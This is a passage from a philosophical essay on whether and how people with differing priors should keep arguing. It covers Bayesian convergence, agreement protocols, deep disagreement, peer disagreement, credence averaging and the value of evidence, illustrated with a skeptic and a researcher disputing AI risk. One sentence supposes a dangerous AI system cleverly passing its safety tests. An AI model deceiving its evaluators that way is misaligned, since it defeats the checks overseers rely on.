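A version of the coin example shows why. The skeptic and the researcher now see only a clerk's record of the tosses, and each thinks there is a 10% chance that the clerk swapped heads and tails throughout. The record settles at 60% heads. Either this is the 60% coin and the record is right, or it is the 40% coin and the clerk swapped the labels. Both explanations fit the record equally well however long it gets, so it can multiply each person's odds on the 60% coin by at most 0.9/0.1, or 9. The skeptic ends up 1.1% confident that this is the 60% coin, and the researcher 69%.

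This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins. The two people come to agree about the future data, since both expect 60% of the next entries to be heads. They still disagree about which coin it is, which the record never directly reveals.

In this example the disagreement would disappear if both were nearly certain that the clerk was honest. Acemoglu and his co-authors proved that in other cases a very small doubt about how to read the data can leave a large disagreement. Suppose someone expects evidence of a certain strength, and the long-run frequencies turn out differently. They then have to compare explanations that all seemed very unlikely beforehand. The ratio between the probabilities of those explanations may be moderate, and someone who had expected different frequencies may get a very different ratio.

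If a dangerous AI system might be clever enough to pass its safety tests, a thousand more passes of the same kind may do little to bring a skeptic and a researcher closer to agreement about whether a system is safe. They would do better to find out whether a dangerous system could pass the tests.

### Agreement without a shared prior

Two recent lines of work examine whether people, or people and AI systems, can agree without a common prior. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculated how much communication this might take. The setting has N participants and M questions, each with up to D possible states. On every question, the participants want to agree to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

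Nayebi proved that in some cases, any method for getting N participants to agree on M questions to within ε requires them to exchange a number of bits at least proportional to MN² log(1/ε), even if they are perfect reasoners with unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of questions doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of participants quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that getting many people and machines to agree on a long list of values inherently takes a lot of communication. For two people with one question, the minimum is tiny, so it gives them no reason to stop arguing.

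The upper bound on the number of messages is proportional to MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). For two people (N = 2) and one question (M = 1), the first term is 4D. If the question depends on 40 yes-or-no matters, D is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Aaronson's bound for people with a common prior has no term comparable to MN²D.

The term comes from the first stage of Nayebi's procedure, in which the participants exchange estimates until their beliefs fit a common prior. They then adopt that prior and continue as Aaronson's participants would. The proof assumes that as long as people disagree, some message will soon surprise one of them and add to what they know. Alice and Bob are a counterexample, because they still disagree at 1/3 and 5/6 but neither can surprise the other. Some prior fits both their beliefs, but as before it gives the true state no probability, and Bob has no reason to adopt it. The upper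 bound is therefore better read as a limit on how much communication the procedure needs when people are willing to replace their priors than as a prediction that people who keep theirs will eventually agree.

Nayebi also assumes that everyone knows what information the others might have, and updates correctly on what they say. The defence of such idealisations is that anything hard for perfect reasoners will be at least as hard for real ones. This defence supports the lower bound but not the upper one, because a procedure that works for perfect reasoners may not work for real ones. Nayebi shows that the procedure can perform very badly when participants learn about each other's priors by sampling from them. If the priors differ only over a state with a probability of about one in a million, participants may need on the order of a million samples to notice. Disagreements about rare disasters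 can have this form.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. In the paper's main example, a doctor and a computer model see different information about a series of patients. For each patient, they take turns announcing a probability until their probabilities are within ε of each other, then learn the true outcome before moving to the next patient.

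The doctor and the model must each be calibrated in a slightly stronger sense. Among patients for whom the doctor has just said 50% and the model replies 70%, about 70% must turn out to be ill. The doctor's replies must meet the same standard. If both sets of replies do, then over a long enough series of patients the two will agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds for all but a fraction δ of the patients. This is the same as Aaronson's bound, but neither needs a prior or has to work out what the other must have seen.

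The proof adds up the reductions in squared error from each reply. When the doctor estimates 50% and the model then estimates 70%, the model's squared error is lower by an average of 0.2², or 0.04. Similarly, a reply that differs from the previous estimate by more than ε lowers the average squared error by more than ε². If more than a fraction δ of the conversations were still unresolved after K rounds, the total reduction would be greater than Kδε². The squared error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so K can't be larger than 1/(ε²δ).

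Calibration is a much weaker requirement than perfect rationality, and Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to make any predictive model meet it. The doctor and the model can also skip the probabilities and name only the treatment they would choose. They then need at most 1/(εδ) rounds to find treatments that both consider nearly as good as their own. But they need many similar cases and prompt feedback on each one. For a single conversation, Collina and colleagues still assume two Bayesians who share a correct prior. The skeptic and the concerned researcher can't check their calibration on repeated existential catastrophes. They could check it on smaller questions that resolve soon, but they might still disagree about what those results imply for catastrophe.

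Agreement also doesn't guarantee a good answer, as the dice example showed. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, identified a condition under which two people who exchange only predictions can do as well as the best of a given set of methods that use both people's information. The condition is that whenever one of those methods could beat a constant guess, at least one of the two people could also beat a constant guess using only their own information. The dice example fails this condition because knowing one roll doesn't help predict whether the two match.

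People who stop as soon as they agree may stop too early. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) studied people who share a goal and a prior but have different observations. They constructed cases in which the participants immediately agree on an action with a payoff of at most 1/32, on a scale that goes up to 1, even though exchanging ten well-chosen bits would lead them to the best decision. Further conversation might change that action. In some cases, the number of rounds needed to reach an agreement that further exchange would not change grows in proportion to the number of things each person might have observed.

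## Are some disagreements too deep for argument?

Alice and Bob never agreed on a probability, but they agreed on which states were possible, what each announcement ruled out and what further fact would settle the matter. Many people who disagree share much less. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, Fogelin (2005) argued that some of them lack what makes argument possible.

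### Fogelin's argument

The American philosopher Robert Fogelin began with two people running errands. One explains his route by saying he wants to pick up the fish last. The other says they should go to the grocery shop last because the ice cream will melt. Each remark works as a reason because both people know the local roads and prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream, though neither says so. People also share ways of settling questions of fact. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can look in the record book, and Fogelin thinks it is a waste of time to talk to a fan who isn't convinced by it.

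His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To argue with someone is to offer them grounds they ought to accept, and this is possible only against a background of beliefs, preferences and procedures that both people share.
2. In a deep disagreement, the parties' underlying principles clash, so they lack the background they would need.
3. Therefore argument cannot resolve a deep disagreement.

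Fogelin thought that people in a deep disagreement could go on using the language of argument, but that doing so was pointless because argument relies on common ground they didn't have. This is a stronger claim than that such disagreements never end. The possibility of argument shrinks gradually as people share less.

He called the underlying principles framework propositions, which people use as premises but rarely examine. The idea comes from *On Certainty*, the last notebooks of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that our questions and doubts depend on some propositions being exempt from doubt, like hinges on which a door turns. His examples include having two hands and never having been to the moon. Wittgenstein also imagined meeting people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. He thought we could give them reasons only up to a point, and that "at the end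 of reasons comes persuasion".

One of Fogelin's examples is the dispute over affirmative action quotas. Opponents object that quotas help some people whom prejudice never harmed and burden others who never gained from it. A supporter can grant this and reply that one group wronged another, so the wronged group is owed redress. The opponents assume that only individuals can have moral claims, while the supporter assumes that groups can have them too. More history or statistics won't help, because both sides may already accept the same facts. Fogelin doubted that arguing about the assumption itself would settle the dispute, because anyone who looks for the source of a deep disagreement finds a whole system of beliefs, models and ways of living that support one another.

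The first premise is plausible, but Fogelin's cases fit the second one badly. Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, pointed out that people have argued about abortion and quotas for years, sometimes at an exceptionally high level, and that they share a great deal, enough to argue with each other even if not enough to agree. Turner and Wright, in *Revisiting Deep Disagreement*, also noticed that Fogelin conflated the claim that argument can't resolve some disagreements with the more radical claim that nothing rational can.

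### What the two sides lack

Later writers have disagreed about what clashes in a deep disagreement. Pritchard (2021), in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, treats clashes of hinge commitments as the clearest cases. These are certainties that people rarely put into words, never chose and can't give up just by noticing that they have no grounds for them. Someone who realises they can't prove they have hands goes on using them as before. Someone raised in a religious community may be certain of God's existence in the same way, while someone with a secular upbringing is not.

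Pritchard still thinks such people can settle their differences rationally. In his view, every hinge expresses one general commitment, that we are not radically mistaken, and the form it takes depends on what else a person believes. For example, if space travel became routine, people could sensibly wonder whether they had ever been to the moon. So although arguing directly against a hinge is fruitless, arguing about the beliefs around it may change it over time. Pritchard adds that people who understand each other at all must share many hinges. This gives them a starting point, but the hinges they share may not bear on their disagreement. A believer and an atheist are both certain that they have hands, but that doesn't help them settle whether God exists.

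Michael Lynch sees deep disagreements as clashes over basic epistemic principles, meaning rules about which methods lead to the truth. *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement* (Melchior 2024) quotes his four conditions. The parties have a common goal, such as finding out how old the Earth is. Their principles favour different methods, which can give incompatible answers. No further principle that both accept would settle the dispute. And each side can defend its principle only by relying on it, as when a scientist defends observation by citing its observed success, or a creationist defends the authority of scripture by citing scripture. In Klemens Kappel's looser version, a particular dispute becomes entangled with general ones about evidence, standards of argument or methods of inquiry. Chris Ranalli, whom Melchior also quotes, objects that Lynch makes deep disagreements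 irresolvable by definition, when whether they can be resolved ought to be an open question.

A third reading, which needs no special class of propositions, is that some people share too little common ground to argue. Henderson (2020) observes in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* that argumentation theorists usually take Fogelin to mean this. Turner and Wright give an example of how much common ground an ordinary argument requires. Some students find a professor's office empty, see a steaming cup of coffee on the desk and conclude that she will be back soon. They are relying on an unlimited list of things nobody mentions: hot coffee cools, people drink it at work, cups don't materialise on desks. Someone who knew little of this would need an education before the argument could persuade them. Most of us are in that position with a palaeobiologist's case that all living things share an ancestor.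 On this reading, people who can't resolve a disagreement by argument today may be able to after a few years of study.

### Can reason do anything?

Lugg's main reply to Fogelin was that people often reach common ground by arguing and don't need it beforehand. They can bring out hidden strengths in their own views and hidden weaknesses in their opponents', or negotiate a position both sides can accept for now. He thought the debate over quotas was already moving toward such a position.

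Davson-Galle's *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements* (1992) uses an imaginary conversation to test whether some disagreements are too deep for argument. Jill says that people shouldn't be equal before the law because they aren't equal, since some are smart and some are not. Jack replies that she is using "equal" in two senses. If Jill already half-knew this, or if Jack can derive it from other things she believes, his argument may work, but then the disagreement was shallow. If nothing she believes supports the distinction, he can only put it to her and hope she sees it, which Davson-Galle calls non-rational and compares to opening a blind so that someone can see it is raining.

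The conversation seems to support Fogelin's claim that argument can't resolve some disagreements, but not his claim that they are beyond reason. A person who looks out of the window and concludes that it is raining is being reasonable, although nobody has given them an argument. Turner and Wright likewise accept that people can build a shared background, but deny that doing so is arguing. When arguments fail, it may still be worth showing someone how a method works or teaching them the subject.

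Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues instead that people can rationally resolve a deep disagreement by suspending judgment. Suppose two people disagree about who won baseball's World Series in 1955, and each finds support in an equally trustworthy encyclopedia. Both should suspend judgment until they have a reason to distrust one of the books. They will then have resolved their disagreement, though not the issue. Feldman says the same about whether groups have moral standing. The evidence, broadly understood, favours the claim, counts against it or is neutral, and both people should believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgment accordingly. If someone objects that each side's framework determines what counts as evidence, he answers that people can discuss that question too, and suspend judgment on it if nothing favours either side.

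Melchior thinks it would be odd to say that a scientist and a creationist had rationally resolved their dispute about the age of the Earth if both suspended judgment. But Feldman recommends suspending judgment only when the evidence is neutral, so he can say that the creationist should give way. The real weakness in Feldman's view is that it describes what people ought to conclude, and the creationist rejects the standard the scientist would use to show it. Suspending judgment also doesn't settle whether a legislature should adopt quotas.

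Henderson objects that Feldman sets too low a standard for resolving a disagreement. Drawing on the philosopher Isaac Levi, she imagines one person who is certain of a claim and another who is certain that it is false. To investigate it together, both first give up their certainty. By Feldman's standard, this resolves their disagreement before they have exchanged any arguments, even though they agree only that the claim is either true or false. Henderson calls an argument productive if it adds to the relevant common ground, and counts a disagreement as substantially resolved when the parties have common ground on everything important to the issue. This is a better measure for people deciding whether to continue, because they can make progress without reaching a verdict, and the example shows that they can also come to share an attitude without making progress. But Henderson doesn't refute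 Fogelin. She shows that Feldman's answer doesn't settle Fogelin's question, and she leaves open how much people must share before an argument can be productive.

Godden and Brenner (2010), in *Wittgenstein and the Logic of Deep Disagreement*, offer the best evidence that reason can help to change a framework. They think that people in a deep disagreement differ over concepts, much as people might differ over which measure to use rather than over the result of a measurement. For example, the philosopher John Wisdom thought as a boy that 3 × 0 was 3, because he took multiplying by nothing to mean not multiplying at all. His tutor pointed out that 3 × 3 is three threes, 3 × 2 is two threes and 3 × 1 is one three, so 3 × 0 should be zero threes. This didn't strictly prove the boy wrong, but it let him see how the answer fitted the system he was learning. The Pythagoreans, who recognised only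 whole numbers and fractions, may have weighed similar analogies before anyone accepted the square root of two as a number.

Godden and Brenner call this rational persuasion, and it is very different from bribery or intimidation. But Wisdom accepted the rest of the multiplication table and was there to be taught, whereas neither side in the quota debate thinks it is there to learn from the other. Godden and Brenner concede that a preacher's reasons are more like motives than evidence. Wee (2025), in *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, also treats deep disagreements as disputes about concepts, such as "evidence" in arguments over vaccines and "fairness" in arguments over affirmative action. Wee expects the moral disagreements to be harder to resolve.

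Melchior would rather drop the notion of deep disagreement. Fogelin introduced it as a technical term, so philosophers have no everyday concept against which to test their rival theories, as they do with knowledge or truth. They also disagree about the standard examples. Fogelin used moral controversies, while many recent writers prefer creationism or conspiracy theories. Melchior proposes studying disputes over hinges and disputes over epistemic principles separately, along with the conditions under which a disagreement is rationally irresolvable. This is sensible, since a remedy for one kind of dispute may not work for another. But however philosophers classify a dispute, the people in it still need to know whether argument can help them.

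### Is a hinge just an extreme prior?

A Bayesian might suspect that a hinge is only a very high credence. Suppose someone's odds of having two hands are a million to one, and they think their eyes would mislead them about it one time in a thousand. If they look down and see no hands, their odds fall to about a thousand to one, so they are still 99.9% sure that they have hands and should suspect their eyes. This is close to Wittgenstein's point that having two hands is as certain as anything he could offer as evidence for it. Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, connects that point with Aristotle's principle that a justification must start from something more certain than what it justifies. The Bayesian account also fits Pritchard's example of someone waking in hospital after a serious car accident. That person's prior for having both hands is much lower, so looking is informative.

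The comparison fails when more evidence comes in. A second, independent test as reliable as the first would bring the odds down to about even, whereas a hinge is supposed to be exempt from such tests. If the credence is set at exactly 1, no evidence can lower it, yet hinges do change. Levi's inquirers give up certainties in order to investigate them, and Bayes' rule has no step for doing that. Pritchard goes further and denies that a hinge commitment is an ordinary belief at all, in which case it may be a mistake to give it a credence.

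Lynch's clashes of epistemic principle look more like disputes over likelihoods. When a laboratory dates a piece of wood as 30,000 years old, a scientist might think that result is a hundred times more probable if the Earth is ancient than if it is young. A creationist who thinks the method is worthless gives the result a likelihood ratio of 1. More dates from the same laboratory won't bring them together, for the same reason that a longer record from the untrustworthy clerk didn't. They might make progress by testing the method on timber from a building whose age they both accept. If that settled the matter, they shared a principle, and by Lynch's conditions their disagreement was never deep. If the creationist rejects every such check, they also disagree about the likelihoods of the checks' results.

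Credences can't represent some of the other cases. Bayesian updating moves credence among possibilities fixed in advance, and a Pythagorean with no concept of an irrational number had no such possibility to consider. Wisdom's tutor supplied no new evidence, because an ideal Bayesian would have been certain from the start that 3 × 0 is 0. Someone could assign a probability to "groups can have moral claims", but that number wouldn't show what they would count as a reason for or against it. Fogelin noted that deep disagreements can also come from conflicting preferences, which aren't probabilities.

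A lasting disagreement between Bayesians therefore need not be deep. Alice and Bob shared everything Fogelin thought argument required, and lacked only a fact. People in a deep disagreement may have plenty of facts but disagree about what those facts support.

### How to recognise a deep disagreement

The most useful test of whether a disagreement is deep is whether the two sides agree on what would settle it. Adams points out in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep* that people may never establish who killed President Kennedy, but they broadly agree on what evidence would show it, so their disagreement isn't deep. Adams also discusses Terri Schiavo, a woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought over whether to remove her feeding tube. They disagreed about what she would have wanted, but agreed that her wishes mattered and how one might normally discover them. The better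 candidate for a deep disagreement was whether removing a feeding tube is always an impermissible act of starvation or sometimes an act of compassion. If a skeptic and a concerned researcher can name an event that both would accept as strong evidence about AI risk, at least that part of their dispute isn't deep.

A misunderstanding usually disappears when people rephrase their claims. Godden and Brenner add that if two groups disagree about everything that bears on a statement, they probably mean different things by it. In a deep disagreement, their uses of the words only partly overlap. For instance, they might agree on what would follow if the statement were true but not on what would count as evidence for it.

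One way to detect stubbornness is to apply the same reasoning to a case where less is at stake. Fogelin's pig-headed person rejects reasons whose force they would recognise if they had no interest in the outcome. Someone who trusts carbon dating for a Viking ship but not for a bone that challenges their beliefs, and can't explain the difference, may just be stubborn, while someone who distrusts it everywhere and says why may have a different principle.

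Deep disagreements also tend to spread to other questions. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Wittgenstein and Deep Disagreement* describes how a creationist and a scientist who start by arguing about the age of the Earth soon disagree about carbon dating and whether scientific institutions can be trusted. Turner and Wright note that such disputes turn into disputes about who is competent to judge. Davson-Galle argues, however, that a clash over a single basic proposition can be enough to make a disagreement deep.

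None of these signs is conclusive. People on both sides of the feeding-tube question might find they agree that the patient's best interests should decide, which might or might not help them. Adams concludes that they could be sure their disagreement was deep only after trying every shared belief that might resolve it, which nobody at a hospital bedside has time to do. He therefore advises people to carry on as if reasons could settle the matter. But *Introduction* (Turner and Campolo, 2005) summarises Chris Campolo's view that searching for common ground at ever more general levels can damage people's ability to reason, and that sometimes they shouldn't attempt a resolution at all. Adams's advice suits a hospital committee, which has to reach a decision and justify it to the family. Two people with nothing to decide can reasonably stop sooner, for instance when each has seriously tried several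 times to name evidence the other would accept, and failed.

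## Should you move toward someone whose priors you reject?

People who stop arguing still have to decide how much weight to give the other person's credence as evidence. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that if he had no more reason to suspect error in the other person's mind than in his own, he had to retreat to "a state of neutrality". Most of the recent debate is about epistemic peers. A person's epistemic peer on a question is someone they judge, setting the present dispute aside, to be as likely as themselves to be right about it.

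### The restaurant bill

Five friends finish dinner, add a 20% tip and split the bill evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one calculates $43 and the other $45. The two have done this many times and usually agreed. When they didn't, each was right about half the time. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, concludes that each should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

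The equal weight view extends this verdict to other disagreements. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) defends a version in which each diner asks what chance they would have given themselves, before doing the sum, of being right if they and their friend disagreed in circumstances like these. Once they do disagree, they should give their own answer that probability, which is 50% when the friend is a peer. Feldman recommends suspending judgment when equally careful people draw opposite conclusions from the same information, as he does in his reply to Fogelin.

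In his main argument, Elga imagines two friends who judge the winners of a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one friend could reasonably be 70% sure of being right whenever the two disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements that friend would expect to have been right about seventy times, and would conclude, without having checked a single race, that he or she was the better judge of the two. Elga thinks it would be absurd to reach that conclusion this way, no matter which friend had actually judged better.

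The view doesn't require anyone to take every answer seriously. If the friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, the first diner could ignore it. Christensen points out that checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and that the friend has evidently not made that check.

Philosophers on the steadfast side of the debate think a person can sometimes keep their view. Kelly (2006) argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that what each person should believe usually depends on who has in fact weighed the evidence correctly. Equally good chess players don't always draw, and likewise a person can think that a peer has made a mistake this time and still regard them as a peer. Christensen replies that if seventeen people who are expert at arithmetic all got $45 at a bigger dinner party, someone who kept full confidence in $43 would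 be irrational, even if $43 were correct.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, largely concedes this point. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should become less sure of it if every colleague independently judges it unsound. But Kelly rejects equal weight because it seems to make the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two people have credences of 0.7 and 0.9 when their evidence supports only 0.3. If they split the difference, they will settle on 0.8, but comparing two bad estimates doesn't seem to make 0.8 reasonable. Kelly thinks people should count both the original evidence and what others made of it.

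Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, replies that the view covers only how to respond to one piece of evidence, the other person's opinion, and that responding well to it doesn't undo earlier mistakes. That answers the objection, but Kelly's view also has a practical problem. The skeptic and the concerned researcher each think they are the one who weighed the evidence correctly, so both could take Kelly's advice as permission to keep their opinions.

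Someone who holds the equal weight view would also have to start abandoning it if they met a peer who rejects it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that a view is incoherent for this reason if it always recommends moving toward a peer's position, so he exempts disagreements about how to respond to disagreement.

### Disputes without peers

Almost everyone has thoughtful, well-informed friends who disagree with them about politics, so the equal weight view seems to require people to suspend judgment on nearly everything controversial. Elga denies this, because people in such disputes rarely have grounds to count each other as peers.

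A person can judge how reliable a friend is on a problem like 5,243,324 × 922 from her training and track record, which don't depend on the answer. Elga contrasts this with the case of Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions.

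When Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still has her views on the other questions, and they suggest that Beth is less likely than she is to be right about it. Ann can grant that Beth is just as clever, honest and well informed, and still not count her as a peer on abortion. The equal weight view therefore doesn't require Ann to move halfway toward Beth's view. If Ann thinks Beth has gone wrong often enough on related questions, she should even become more confident in her own view when she learns that Beth disagrees.

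But Beth disputes Ann's views on those questions too. A critic could tell Ann to treat all these questions as one big question and set it aside. Elga answers that there would then be no fact about how reliable Ann thinks Beth is. Someone who has met Jennifer Lopez can set aside what the tabloids say and ask what they think of her. They can't do the same with the belief that the Earth exists, because too many of their other beliefs depend on it. Ann may admire Beth's mathematics and film criticism, but her opinion about whether such abilities make someone good at ethics is itself part of her ethical outlook. Once she sets that outlook aside, she has no basis for calling Beth a peer, an inferior or a superior, and Beth is in the same position.

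The skeptic and the concerned researcher may also be in this position. They probably disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether people will be able to control it, and how much past false alarms matter. The skeptic might have an excellent record of forecasting elections, and the researcher might have spent years studying AI systems, but they may disagree about which of these helps a person judge the risk of catastrophe. If so, Elga's view doesn't require either of them to move.

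### Can anyone dismiss an opponent this way?

This looks too convenient, because the more two people disagree about, the less either has to listen. The skeptic could say that the researcher is wrong about the pace of AI and about control, and so isn't worth trusting about catastrophe. Elga replies that people should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind, and that the only issue is how much the bare fact of disagreement should move them. Elga adds that people who differ on only a few related questions are often nearly peers and should change their views a good deal, more than most people do. That second point doesn't cover the widest disagreements, which are the ones the objection is about.

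Under Christensen's independence principle, when I decide how far to trust someone's belief about a claim, I may not rely on the reasoning that led me to my own belief about it. This rules out the crudest kind of dismissal, in which I argue that the claim is true, that she denies it, and that I can therefore ignore her. Otherwise, an amateur could dismiss any number of experts who disagreed with him.

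I may still use facts about how I reasoned. Suppose a diner works out on paper that their share of a bill is $43 and checks it repeatedly with a calculator. A friend who seems to have done the same then says it is $45. Many people feel that the diner needn't move far toward the friend's answer. Christensen agrees, because two people who check this carefully almost never get different answers. One of them is probably joking, lying or unwell, and the diner can rule this out more confidently for themselves than for the friend. The diner could have reasoned this way before seeing the bill, so the argument doesn't assume that $43 is right.

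Philosophers still disagree about how much the principle covers. In *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, Brauer notes that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean one particular run through an argument or any reasoning of that type. On the narrower reading, a diner who redoes the sum after the disagreement could use the new result.

It is also unclear whether Ann may cite Beth's views on souls. If the principle covers only Ann's reasoning about abortion, she may. If it covers her reasoning about the whole web of related issues, Christensen doubts Elga's claim that Ann would have no opinion of Beth left, since she would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. Christensen also thinks the pressure to move should fade gradually as a disagreement widens, but it is hard to see how it could on Elga's account.

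Christensen therefore compares two rules. The first requires a person to move toward the other's view unless they have independent reason to think that they are more likely to be right. This leads to general skepticism. If a stranger in a foil hat disputes nearly everything a person believes, including that they are sane, the person has almost no independent reason to distrust him, and so must move. Christensen prefers the second rule, which requires people to move only insofar as they have good independent reason to think the other person is equally likely to be right. The person has hardly any such reason in the stranger's case, so they can keep their beliefs.

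By this rule the skeptic should probably move somewhat toward the researcher's view, because the researcher's care, honesty and knowledge of the literature are independent reasons for respect. These reasons are weaker than a long record of correctly dividing restaurant bills would be. Christensen admits that nobody has a general formula for how far to move.

### One rational credence or several?

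Uniqueness is the view that a given body of evidence supports exactly one credence in a claim. Permissivism is the view that it sometimes supports several. Kelly explains that in Bayesian terms, uniqueness means there is only one rational prior. Subjective Bayesians are at the permissive extreme because they allow any coherent prior, but most stricter Bayesians don't accept uniqueness either.

Kelly thinks the equal weight view depends on uniqueness. Suppose two people have the same evidence, one has a credence of 0.7 and the other's is slightly lower, and both have known all along that either credence would be reasonable. It is hard to see why meeting should change either credence. Elga says the equal weight view doesn't presuppose uniqueness, but this example makes the view difficult to defend without uniqueness.

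Christensen argues against this relaxed view with a case of two doctors who share a seriously ill patient. One theory of the illness is simpler, and the other fits the data slightly better. The first doctor gives the simpler theory 65% and the second gives it 35%. If the simpler theory is right, the patient's best chance is an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks the first doctor can't tell the second that 35% is just as well supported and then order the treatment. The first doctor should either conclude that the second has weighed the evidence badly or move toward the second's view. A permissivist could reply that 50% is only one more permissible credence, so the doctor doesn't have to adopt it. I think that reply is fair about belief, but it doesn't settle whether to order the treatment.

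If uniqueness is true and the skeptic and the researcher have the same evidence, at least one of them has the wrong credence, and neither can defend theirs by saying "that's just my prior". The skeptic then needs an independent reason to think the researcher made the mistake. If permissivism is true, both credences might be rational, and the researcher's 20% needn't be evidence that the skeptic has made a mistake.

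Permissivism has limits. Christensen points out that the further apart two credences are, the less likely it is that both are reasonable, and the odds here differ by a factor of 208. Hanson's argument about pre-priors would still trouble someone who thinks they got a permissible prior by accident. Permissivism also doesn't help people who reject each other's priors as unreasonable. Each thinks the other has made a mistake and needs independent grounds for thinking so, just as they would under uniqueness.

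### Two ways to split the difference

Suppose the skeptic and the researcher decide to meet in the middle. Kelly's example of splitting the difference is an agnostic at 0.5 and an atheist at 0.1 who both move to 0.3. The same method takes 0.12% and 20% to about 10.1%. But they could instead take the geometric mean of their odds, which means multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root:

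√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173, or a probability of about 1.7%

The ordinary average is a lopsided compromise when measured in odds, because it multiplies the skeptic's odds by about 93 and divides the researcher's by only 2.2. The geometric mean of their odds multiplies the skeptic's and divides the researcher's by the same factor, about 14.

The ordinary average suits people who think that one of them is right and the other has made a mistake, but can't tell which. If 0.12% and 20% are equally likely to be the right credence, the average is 10.1%. The restaurant bill is a case of this kind, and neither diner should conclude that the share is $44. On this reading, even a modest doubt moves the skeptic a long way. If there is only a one in ten chance that the researcher is right, the skeptic should move from 0.12% to about 2.1%.

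The geometric mean suits two people who think they have each misjudged the strength of a large body of evidence by some unknown factor. If their errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, averaging tends to cancel them out. Most disputes about AI risk seem closer to this case because they involve many uncertain judgments. The exception is when one side suspects that it has missed a single decisive argument.

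The two methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both people see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100. With the geometric mean, they end up at 63% whether they compromise before or after updating. With the ordinary average, they reach 92% if they compromise first and 53% if they update first. The results differ because the researcher's prior made the evidence more probable than the skeptic's did. The evidence therefore also suggests that the researcher was right, but a 50–50 average taken after updating ignores this.

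Sometimes neither average is appropriate. Christensen describes two peers with credences of 0.92 and 0.91, who have each allowed for the chance of a mistake in their own reasoning. When they find that they nearly agree, both should move above 0.92, because each has confirmed the other's reasoning. If the skeptic and the researcher had both started at 1% and then seen entirely independent evidence, they should multiply their likelihood ratios instead of averaging their credences, which would put them both at about 2.9%.

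If two people have the same evidence and disagree only because they started from different priors, and each accepts the other's prior as reasonable, then neither has a mistake to correct or new evidence to share. They may still need a single estimate, perhaps to set a joint budget for safety research, and they can bargain over one without either believing it.

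## How do you work out whether another round of argument is worth having?

However much weight the skeptic and the concerned researcher give each other's credences, they still have to decide whether to argue again. The obvious rule is to hold another round only if its expected benefit outweighs its downsides. But the benefit is hard to estimate, and people who disagree tend to misjudge it in a predictable way.

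### Free evidence and costly evidence

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that if an observation takes no time, effort or money, making it before choosing has at least as much expected utility as choosing straight away. The expected utility is higher unless the same option would be best whatever the observation showed. As Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability that takes account of more evidence. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had left a similar proof in an unpublished note.

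The proof works because a person who has seen the result can still do whatever they would have done without it, so they can't expect to do worse. Suppose two engineers, A and B, are advising a town about its dam. A is 25% confident that the dam has a serious crack, and B is 1% confident. A cracked dam will fail and cause £100 million of damage unless the town first spends £10 million on repairs, so repairing makes sense for anyone more than 10% confident that the dam is cracked. The engineers agree on an inspection that comes out positive 80% of the time if the dam is cracked and 10% of the time if it isn't.

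| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of a positive result | 27.5% | 10.7% |
| Credence after a positive result | 72.7% | 7.5% |
| Credence after a negative result | 6.9% | 0.2% |

A would repair the dam if there were no inspection, but would otherwise repair it only after a positive result, which would cut A's expected bill from £10 million to £7.75 million. The inspection is therefore worth up to £2.25 million to A. It is worth nothing to B, who would leave the dam alone whatever the result, even though a positive one would make B about seven times as confident of a crack.

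Two inspections might change B's mind, so B shouldn't necessarily give up on them. If their errors are independent and both come out positive, B's credence rises to 39%. B could plan to inspect once, and again only if the first result is positive. Before costs, that plan is worth about £480,000 to B, and it is worthwhile if each inspection costs less than about £430,000. B would never start if B judged the first inspection on its own. The benefit of another round should therefore include the value of any later rounds it might lead to.

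Much of this reasoning about inspections also applies to arguments. Ayer's question was about evidence people already have, and Good replied that consulting it is an observation, which is worth making "provided that the cost is negligible". Working through an argument with an opponent is often an observation of this kind. But arguments rarely meet that condition, because each round takes hours that both people could have spent reading or talking to somebody else.

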